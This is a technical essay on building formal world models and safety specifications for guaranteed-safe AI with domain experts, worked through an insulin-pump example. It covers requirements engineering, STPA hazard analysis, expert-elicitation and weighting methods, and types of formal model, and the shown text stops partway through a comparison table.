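# Formal world models and safety specifications built with domain experts: how they are made, checked and kept current

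## World models, specifications and guarantees

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system behaves as it should. Engineers use it on computer chips, aircraft controllers and other systems in which a fault would have serious consequences. The proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings rather than to the physical system, and it requires a statement of acceptable behaviour. Engineers can provide both for a chip, because they built the chip to match its description. In medicine, power supply, driving or law, clinicians, grid engineers and lawyers hold much of the necessary knowledge. Most of them do not write formal languages, so somebody has to translate what they know into mathematics before anything can be proved.

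Some researchers now want proofs of this kind for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that could do serious harm. For example, a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, that estimate may no longer hold. The paper proposes that a safety-critical AI system should instead have a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components together.

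### The three components

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

For example, a person with diabetes may wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with a controller that uses the sensor's readings to run the pump. Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too little leaves it harmfully high, and too much can cause severe low blood sugar, which can kill. The safety specification limits the chance of severe low blood sugar within 24 hours to 1%. The world model describes how glucose responds to insulin, food and exercise, and how inaccurate the sensor can be. The verifier must show that the controller stays within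 the 1% limit in the world the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the components exact types. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the alternatives. A specification ψ takes a controller π and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), possibly only as a range, and the system passes if the result lies within a permissible set.

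For the insulin controller, ψ(π, *m*) can be the highest probability of severe low blood sugar within 24 hours under any of the model's distributions, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.01. A verifier gives a guarantee if it returns the range 0.002 to 0.007, which lies entirely within that set, but not if it returns 0.004 to 0.013, even if the true value is 0.005.

Both π and *m* appear inside the brackets, so the result applies to the controller and the model together. If the model changes, the same controller may get a different number. If ψ changes, say from 24 hours to a week, the old proof no longer covers the specification in use. Under the paper's definition, a guarantee therefore establishes only that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". The definition also requires the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and,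 where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much. This caution can restrict the controller. If a model allows for the patient skipping every meal for a day at any time, it is very safe to reason from, but a controller that must satisfy the specification in that model can give hardly any insulin.

The paper also gives a simple way to account for doubt about the model in the result. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and there are 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. The remaining doubt about the model, about 10%, is too large to certify a risk of 1%.

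### The other kind of world model

In current AI research, "world model" more often means an internal representation that a neural network learns from data such as video or sensor readings and uses to predict what comes next. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li are among the researchers associated with this work. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, grants that these networks predict well but notes that their designers usually don't build in an explicit account of operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty, or causes. For example, a network may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a person who has to vouch for a vehicle's safety needs to know how that safety changes when visibility itself gets worse, which is a causal question.

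The same problem arises in insulin dosing. In medical records, large doses are associated with high blood sugar because clinicians give them to patients whose blood sugar is high. A network that has only learned to predict the records may well reproduce this association. Verifying the controller instead requires predicting what happens to this patient's blood sugar if the controller gives five units now.

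A formal world model can be learned from data. For example, a program can learn an explicit causal model. People must be able to read the result, and its assumptions and uncertainty must be stated in a form that a proof can use.

### What has to follow from what

Software engineers ran into the dependence on assumptions long before anyone proposed proofs for AI. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out a scheme from his work with the computer scientist Pamela Zave. As Zave recounts, it reached its mature form in their joint paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" of the same year. The scheme separates the machine, meaning a computer with its program, from the environment, the part of the world in which people will judge the machine's effects. It then asks for three statements:

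- The requirement *R* is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- The domain knowledge *E* covers what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- The specification *S* says how the machine behaves at its boundary, and mentions only events and states that the machine shares with the environment.

The three must satisfy *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, meaning that *R* can be deduced from *E* and *S*. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. If the argument for the insulin controller depends on an unstated fact about patients, that fact belongs in *E*, where a clinician can see it and object.

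The word "specification" means different things in the two literatures. Jackson's *R* is what Dalrymple and colleagues call the safety specification, his *E* is their world model, and his *S*, which he calls the specification, describes the controller.

*E* matters so much because customers usually care about things the machine cannot sense or control directly. The insulin controller receives a sensor signal and sends commands to a pump, but it has no direct access to the patient's blood or brain. Only the facts in *E*, about sensors and physiology, connect those commands to an episode of severe low blood sugar.

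Suppose, with invented figures, that *E* includes the statement that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by at most 2 millimoles per litre. *S* says that the controller never gives a dose that could, at that rate, take glucose below 5, so at a reading of 11 it may give three units. In the model, insulin alone cannot do harm, and the verifier shows that the risk from everything else in the model, such as sensor faults, stays within the 1% limit. Then the patient spends an afternoon cycling. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and each unit now lowers glucose by 3. The controller reads 11 and gives three units, as specified, and glucose drops to 2, which is dangerously low. The software has no bug, and the proof that *R* follows from *E* and *S* is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee *R* because *E* was false.

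Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, discusses Jackson's example of an aircraft that must allow reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense that condition, so it relies on pulses from the wheels, and the designers assume that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Several things went wrong, but Easterbrook counts the failure of reverse thrust and spoilers to deploy at first touchdown as a major factor.

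He uses the case to separate two activities whose names people often mix up. *Verification* checks a solution against the problem as somebody has written it down. It has two parts: whether the program meets its specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirement on the assumption that the domain knowledge holds. *Validation* checks the written problem against the world, and it too has two parts: whether the analysts found and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood all the relevant domain properties. With sufficiently precise texts a computer could in principle do all of the verification. Validation, in Easterbrook's view, always rests on judgement, because two competent people can disagree about what is true of the world or about what the customer needs. (Teaching slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model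 for requirements engineering*, use the name "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". On Easterbrook's division, checking the entailment is verification.)

The cycling patient shows how the insulin example fails the second validation question. The example also badly fails the first. A controller that never gives insulin easily meets a specification that limits only low blood sugar, but it would put a patient who depends on the pump in mortal danger. Any clinician would notice this if shown the specification in a readable form. The meaning of "severe" also needs to be settled, because a glucose threshold and an episode in which the patient needs another person's help are different events with different probabilities.

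### Levels of world models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possible ways of building the components into levels, according to how much safety each would give if it succeeded, and do not prescribe any one of them.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
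| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | Natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, with a full audit by domain experts | Hand-written statements of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural components that tie some human concepts to physical states |
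| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit, combined into a whole |
| 6 | – | Hand-written statements of comprehensive properties, at great effort |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

The learned networks described on the previous pages are at level 1 of the first ladder when used as simulators. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which state which variables depend on which, with what probabilities, and what changes when someone intervenes. At level 2, developers test the model generator against models from sources such as the scientific literature. At level 3, domain experts review the generated models.

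For most fields in which expert knowledge matters, level 3 seems to be the highest achievable level. Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to the laws of physics, and the paper acknowledges that physics alone does not determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells. Level 5 is impossible for insulin, because for any dose one can imagine a body that it would kill. However, the paper assigns models that engineers write by hand to level 4 or 5 and includes epidemic simulators among its examples. This is hard to reconcile with its definitions, as no one has derived an epidemic simulator from physics. On any plain reading of those definitions, a hand-written glucose model that endocrinologists have checked line by line is a level 3 model.

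The 1% limit on severe low blood sugar is at level 3 of the other ladder. It is short, and a person can write it by hand in an existing logic, but it covers only a small part of what a patient wants from a pump.

One system can mix levels. Engineers can describe the pump's hardware strictly and the patient's behaviour loosely, for instance by *nondeterminism*: the model lists what the patient might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier must cover every possibility. Verifiers are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, which starts at no guarantee and rises through ad-hoc tests and automated searches for failures to sound bounds on the probability of failure (level 9) and proofs short enough for people to check (level 10). According to the paper, a strong guarantee requires level 8 or higher.

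This classification describes what researchers hope to achieve more than what they have achieved. One application the paper sketches is an agent for medical diagnosis. Its world model is a model of the human body and its environment, and its specification is that it should diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment. Both descriptions are far from formal, and most of the work is in turning descriptions like these into formal ones.

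### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort described in these terms is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to its founding thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI can do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Work began in mid-2024 in three technical areas: scaffolding (the languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs), machine learning, and applications.

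ARIA ended the second area when it stopped selecting a team, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. There was now much less reason to have a dedicated team train specialised AI for the programme's tools, since general models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would select no team at all. The programme would instead extend its toolkit from the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification and other uses.

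*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, sets out the new plan as of May 2026. Its author, Nora Ammann, was the programme's technical specialist and now directs it. She says the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling. Another reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Two technical areas remain, tooling and applications. Tooling covers theory, infrastructure, interaction between people and AI, and "socio-technical integration", which includes the question of whose preferences a specification should express. Applications start with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature, so the fields that depend most on outside experts come later. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

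The part of the thesis that bears most on domain experts is Ammann's remark that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The reasoning follows the Zave–Jackson scheme. A small, well-tested program can check a proof, however long and however obscure its origin, so nobody needs to trust whatever found it, but no program can check in the same way that *E* is true or that *R* is what people want. Ammann therefore calls for tools with which people can write and audit models and specifications, and for help in drawing out knowledge that is tacit, partial or spread over several parties.

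## Drawing out what experts know

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting knowledge or probability judgements from experts. To build a world model for the insulin controller, an analyst needs to learn from endocrinologists, nurses and patients what belongs in the model and what affects what. The analyst also needs estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) tell analysts to define the decision, build a conceptual model and identify its variables before asking anyone for a probability. They also say that expert judgement should not replace data, and is for cases where the data are insufficient and more would be hard to collect.

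### Finding the hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for parts that can break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2020), who wrote the method's handbook with Leveson, lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes it can help people anticipate. STPA is useful here because a false assumption about exercise harmed the cycling patient.

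The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Here is how they might apply to the insulin controller.

The group begins with the losses it wants to prevent. For the pump, these are the patient's death or injury and lasting damage to the patient's organs. The group then names the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss and that the design can eliminate or control. For example, the patient may have too much active insulin for their blood sugar level, or too little insulin for hours. "The patient goes cycling" is not a hazard, because the designers cannot control it. Negating each hazard gives a candidate requirement for the safety specification, and the requirement from the second hazard rules out a controller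 that never gives insulin. Losses can also be economic. In an exercise about a chemical reactor with a toxic catalyst, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss alongside deaths from exposure, and so treats an inability to make the product as a hazard.

The group next draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and devices in the system. The endocrinologist sets the controller's limits and sees a report every few months. The patient enters meals into the controller and reads its display. The controller commands the pump and receives the sensor's readings. The pump acts on the body. Drawing the diagram often shows the group a missing line. Here, for example, the controller receives no signal that the patient is exercising.

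The group then takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA asks this in four ways:

| What happens to the command | Example for the insulin controller | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No insulin while glucose keeps rising after a meal | Too little insulin |
| The controller gives it | A correcting dose while the patient is cycling | Too much insulin |
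| The controller gives it too early or too late | Meal insulin 90 minutes late, so that it peaks after the body has absorbed the food | Too much insulin |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Background insulin continues for hours after the sensor has stopped sending readings | Too much insulin |

Clinicians have to supply the examples, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances. A dose of three units that is right at one moment can be dangerous at another.

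Finally, the group asks why the controller would do such a thing. STPA gives every controller a "process model", meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, and many scenarios start with a false belief. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold, which sends the computer a false signal that the craft has touched down. The computer treats the craft as landed and disables the thruster in mid-air, and the craft crashes.

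The insulin controller has similar scenarios. In one, a child sleeps on the sensor, the pressure lowers the reading, and the controller withholds insulin for half the night. In another, a parent thinks the pump is slow and gives an injection by hand, and the controller, which has no record of it, doses again. Both can happen without a fault in the software or the pump. They also show the analyst that the domain knowledge needs a variable for pressure on the sensor, and either a variable for outside injections or an explicit assumption that there are none.

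The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is weaker than its popularity might suggest. Leveson (2003) reports that an STPA analysis was more comprehensive and complete than a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. But STPA is her own method, so the comparison was not independent. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, and none of its steps can show that the list of scenarios is complete.

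### Drawing the causal graph

A list of scenarios doesn't yet determine what happens if the controller gives five units now. For that the analyst needs a causal graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X, with the other variables in the graph held fixed, would change the probabilities for Y. If the graph has no loops, the joint distribution factorises into one term per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

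where the parents of a variable are those with an arrow into it. The experts therefore never have to think about all the variables at once.

A sensible order is to start from the outcome and work backwards. The analyst writes down "glucose at 10:30" and asks the endocrinologist what directly changes it. She lists glucose at 10:00, insulin already in the blood, food, and how sensitive the body is to insulin. The analyst then asks the same about each of those, and learns that exercise raises sensitivity and that alcohol stops the liver from releasing glucose, sometimes hours later. The variables need times because the pump works in a loop. Glucose affects the reading, the reading affects the dose, and the dose affects glucose. Using a separate copy of each variable for each time step turns the loop into a chain that runs forwards, so the factorisation works.

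Every variable also needs a definition precise enough for two people to record the same value. "Exercise" could mean a heart rate above 120 for twenty minutes or whatever the patient calls exercise, and the two may have different effects.

The missing arrows deserve more time than the ones on the page. Leaving an arrow out is a much stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for an effect that may turn out to be nearly zero. People often leave an arrow out because they didn't think of it. With 8 variables there are 28 pairs, few enough to go through one by one. For each pair, the analyst should also ask whether something outside the graph affects both variables. Illness, for example, raises glucose and may also lead a clinician to raise the dose.

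The analyst can also work out what the graph implies and read it back in ordinary language. Suppose the only arrow into the sensor reading comes from current glucose. The graph then implies that once you know the true glucose, you can learn nothing more from the reading about whether the patient is exercising. An endocrinologist would object, because the sensor sits under the skin and its reading lags behind blood glucose. When exercise makes glucose fall quickly, the reading is too high. She might never have mentioned the lag when asked to list variables, but she recognises the mistake at once. The graph needs another arrow, from glucose's rate of change to the reading.

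The number of probabilities experts must supply grows quickly with the number of parents. If severe low blood sugar has five parents that are each either present or absent, its table needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities. Hanea and colleagues report advice that about 20 questions is reasonable for a day's elicitation, so this one table would take more than a day. If each cause can produce the outcome independently, with probability qᵢ, experts need to give only five numbers, because the probability of the outcome is 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ), taken over the causes present. This formula would be wrong for insulin, because exercise multiplies the effect of a dose rather than adding a separate risk. The analyst should therefore ask the experts how the causes combine before choosing a formula.

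### What would make this false?

People who are good at a job know a lot they cannot list on request. A nurse who has looked after pump users for twenty years may well mention pressure on the sensor when asked to describe the last night the readings made no sense, though she probably would not if asked to list the causes of false readings. Concrete cases help because she can replay what happened, including details she never thought of as knowledge.

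The same approach works on statements already in the model. The analyst reads out "one unit lowers this patient's glucose by at most 2 millimoles per litre" and asks what would make it false. In a stronger version, the analyst asks experts to imagine that it is next year, a patient has died of low blood sugar although the pump did exactly what its specification required, and this statement turned out to be wrong. The experts then have to explain what happened. Explaining an event instead of defending a claim tends to make them less confident in the claim. They might mention cycling, weight loss, a hot bath, or the end of a course of steroids, which had been making the patient resistant to insulin.

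The analyst has to decide how to handle each answer. They can add a variable, as with exercise, or weaken the statement, for instance from "at most 2" to "at most 4", which covers more cases but makes the controller more cautious. They can also keep the statement and record a condition, such as "not within two weeks of stopping steroids", which somebody then has to enforce.

These questions can only draw out what the people in the room have seen. Patients and parents know things about nights and sports days that endocrinologists mostly don't. Hanea and colleagues recommend panels that are diverse in knowledge, experience, age and gender, and they cite research that found no correlation between credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of judgements about uncertain facts. Ammann would like to see tools developed that surface edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

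### When experts disagree about structure

Some disagreements are about words. If one endocrinologist says stress raises glucose and another says it doesn't, they may mean different things by "stress". The analyst should settle the definitions before assuming the experts disagree about the facts.

Suppose two experts still disagree. One says that stress raises glucose only by making people eat more, and the other says that stress hormones also raise it directly. Their graphs differ by one arrow, so they make different predictions about stressed patients who have not eaten. A clinic with data on such patients can test the two graphs. Without that data, it is safer to include the arrow, which still allows the direct effect to be zero, than to omit it and assume that the effect is zero. Disputes about an arrow's direction are often about timing. Bad sleep and high glucose can each cause the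 other, since tonight's glucose can affect tonight's sleep, which can affect tomorrow's glucose.

Experts sometimes end up with two incompatible accounts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) note in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that when a panel holds two main hypotheses, its members may be more comfortable splitting up and producing separate distributions. I think a safety proof should keep them separate.

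Suppose the verifier calculates a 0.4% risk of severe low blood sugar under one account and 3% under the other, and the panel gives the first account an 80% chance of being true and the second 20%. The weighted average is 0.92%, which meets the 1% limit, but if the second account is true, the risk is three times the limit. Requiring the controller to pass under both accounts avoids this problem but makes it more cautious.

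### Cooke's classical model

Once the structure is in place, some of its numbers will lack good data. Hanea and colleagues advise analysts to ask experts about quantities that someone could in principle measure, and to express probabilities as frequencies where possible. For example, a large enough study could check the answer to "Of 1,000 adults who use this pump and cycle for an hour, how many will need another person's help?"

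An analyst who consults several experts has to combine their answers. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the 1980s, does this by testing the experts. Alongside the target questions, they answer *seed questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four bins, and if the expert is perfectly calibrated, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

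The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, defines it through the quantity

r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, r approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability of an r at least as large as the one observed. High scores are good.

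Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. If the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four bins, the sum is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) = 0.311, so r is 6.22 and the score is about 0.10. Four of the ten values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when about one would be expected. If the values fall 0, 5, 5 and 0, the sum is ln(10/9) = 0.105, r is 2.11 and the score is about 0.55. This expert's ranges may be slightly too wide, but it is hard to tell from ten questions, since even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 35% chance of no misses. The score drops steeply as misses accumulate, and six misses, split 3, 2, 2 and 3, score only 0.002.

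An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. To calculate it, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much an answer differs from a flat distribution over that interval. In the simplest version, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ), where wᵢ is the share of the interval that bin i takes up, and the expert's score is the average over the questions.

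Suppose a seed question asks how many hours per day, on average, patients in an unpublished clinic audit had high glucose. The table shows three invented experts' answers, which give an interval of 1 to 11 hours, or 0 to 12 after the extension. Suppose also that their answers have the same proportions on all ten questions.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% values (hours) | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
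|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 18.2% |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 80.4% |
| C | 1, 6, 11 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 1.4% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. A is overconfident and C's answers give almost no information, so B gets most of the weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. With any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.55, A drops out and B's weight rises to about 98%. The theory requires a cut-off so that, in the long run, experts score best only by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't set the level, so the analyst picks the one that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the seed questions. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, mentions that some practitioners set it low enough to include every expert, which does not really fit the theory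 but has worked well in practice.

The combined result is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert considers likely.

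The tails of the distribution are a problem for safety work. Experts give no estimates above their 95% value, and the model spreads the remaining 5% evenly up to the end of the extended interval. If B gave the values 4, 6 and 8 for a target quantity with the same interval, the chance of exceeding 11.2 would be 1%. If the analyst extended the interval by 20% instead of 10%, that chance would be 1.8%. A proof about a 1% limit can therefore depend on a convention that no expert chose. Where rare values matter, the analyst should ask experts about them directly.

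### Agreement by discussion: SHELF and IDEA

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion rather than the scores used in Cooke's method. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the experts first practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests, expertise and evidence. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles for the quantity being estimated. Asking for the extremes early is meant to keep people from fixing on a central guess. A facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers, shows all the distributions to the group, and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on one distribution, and the facilitator tells them what it implies so they can revise it.

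Experts often cannot agree on what they believe, so in SHELF they try to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. A specialist can keep her own view and still accept that such an observer would give some weight to a colleague's.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines features of both approaches. Experts answer privately, discuss the reasons for their differences, and answer privately again. The analyst then combines the second answers mathematically, so the group does not need to reach a consensus.

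Discussion can correct a misread question or bring up a study that only one expert knows about. It can also let a confident or senior person sway the group, and the method depends on a facilitator who can prevent that. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, the classical model and equal weights while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three combinations did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But the panel had only three members, two of whom had helped write the trial's grant application. The experts had also already thought about each question alone before giving their SHELF answers, so some of the gain may come from thinking twice. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the three protocols.

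### Does weighting by performance help?

There is much more evidence on whether Cooke's weights beat equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. In 32 of them, Cooke's weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights on the seed questions, but this is a weak test because the weights were fitted to those same questions.

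A fair test of performance weights uses questions that played no part in setting them. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions, whose answers are known. Early tests held back one seed question at a time. The statistician Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies.

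Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability for tails is 0.5. Removing one tail from the record gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other, and the combined probability for the missing tail falls to 0.32. Whichever result is removed, the weights shift towards the expert who predicts it badly.

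Their own test sets the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scores the result on the other 20%, over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts, including the original 33, and performance weights did better in 42. If the earlier outcomes stayed the same, performance weights did better in all 16 added studies.

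The advantage of performance weights comes from their narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, they had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so neither score is alarming, but the lower score for performance weights matters in a safety proof, because a range that is too narrow does more harm there than one that is too wide.

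The 2020 paper also measured how far the central estimates were from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted distribution. (The paper calls the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of about 39%.) The weights themselves therefore improved the estimates by a factor of only 1.13 (1.65 divided by 1.46). Most of the gain came from asking experts for full ranges and combining those into a distribution, which an analyst can do without seed questions.

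Critics also doubt that a handful of seed questions can tell good experts from bad. Williams and colleagues report that Bolger and Rowe consider ten too few, and say that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke replied that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on expert performance in their evaluation. Those data show differences much larger than 0.1. Within a study, the best expert's calibration score is typically several orders of magnitude higher than the worst expert's, and only 140 of the 530 experts would pass a conventional 5% test of whether their probabilities were accurate.

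Such gaps could still be luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each artificial expert a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences between real experts were noise, the real panel's average calibration should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting the experts equally would lose nothing.

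This establishes that some experts are reliably better at stating their uncertainty, but not that ten or fifteen seeds will identify them in a particular study. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing 13 seeds. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which seeds were chosen. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. Cooke is also an author of both validation studies, and their main measure is the score his weights aim to maximise, although the data are public for others to test.

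An analyst with good seed questions and a few days of experts' time has reason to use the questions to weight the experts, and to report the equally weighted result beside the weighted one. If a controller passes with one and fails with the other, the proof depends on how the analyst weighted the experts.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

An analyst might use a language model in place of an expert panel because it can answer hundreds of elicitation questions in minutes, while a panel can manage twenty a day. The model can give 5%, 50% and 95% values, so the analyst can score it the same way as an expert. But Cooke's data come from 530 human experts and don't show how well a language model's stated uncertainty matches its errors.

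Seed questions are harder to choose for a language model than for a person. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer, 200, may have been in a language model's training data. A good score would then reflect memory and would not carry over to target questions whose answers nobody has written down. Suitable seed questions for a model are about unpublished measurements or events that happened after its training ended.

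Asking the same language model twenty times is also no substitute for asking twenty experts. The answers all draw on the same training data and are likely to share its mistakes, so close agreement among them is weak evidence. The model can more modestly be used to suggest variables, scenarios and reasons why a statement might be false, which the experts then accept or reject. They can dismiss a bad suggestion after a minute of discussion, whereas a bad probability from the model can go straight into a proof.

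## Building the world model

After the elicitation, the analyst has accident scenarios, a causal graph and ranges for the numbers. A verifier can use these only after someone turns them into a formal model, which specifies the possible states of the patient and the pump and how one state can lead to the next. The analyst first has to choose a kind of model.

### Five kinds of model

A *state machine* lists states and the allowed moves between them. The pump might be idle, delivering, suspended or in alarm, and the model might allow a move from alarm to delivering only after somebody presses a button.

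*Petri nets* suit processes in which many things happen at once. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and add them to others. In a model of a drug supply chain, shipping a batch could take one token from "tested" and one from "free refrigerated truck", so a batch can't ship unless both places hold a token. If ten orders can each be at one of five stages, a state machine that tracks every order separately needs 5¹⁰ states, or nearly ten million. If the orders are interchangeable, a Petri net can describe the same process with five places and ten tokens.

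*Markov decision processes* (MDPs) add probabilities. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. If every state offers only one action, the model is a Markov chain. Once the analyst has fixed the controller's behaviour, any remaining choices belong to the surroundings, such as whether the patient exercises. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) lists several relatives of the MDP. In a partially observable MDP, the decision-maker can't tell certain states apart, which suits a controller that sees only sensor readings. A stochastic game has two or more decision-makers. In all these models, the next step depends only on the current state, so if insulin from three hours ago still matters, the state has to include it.

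A *hybrid automaton* combines a state machine with differential equations. The insulin controller could have two modes, "delivering" and "suspended". In each mode, glucose follows an equation such as dG/dt = m − s·I, where m is the rate at which food and the liver raise glucose, I is the active insulin and s is the patient's sensitivity to it. The controller switches to "suspended" when the glucose reading falls below a threshold. Physiologists and grid engineers often already have equations like this.

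A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code that can also draw random numbers. It can describe almost anything a programmer can simulate, including a patient whose meals depend on the day of the week.

| Model | What a verifier can establish | Where it gets hard |
|---|---|---|
| State machine | The system never reaches a bad state | It cannot express that an event is rare |
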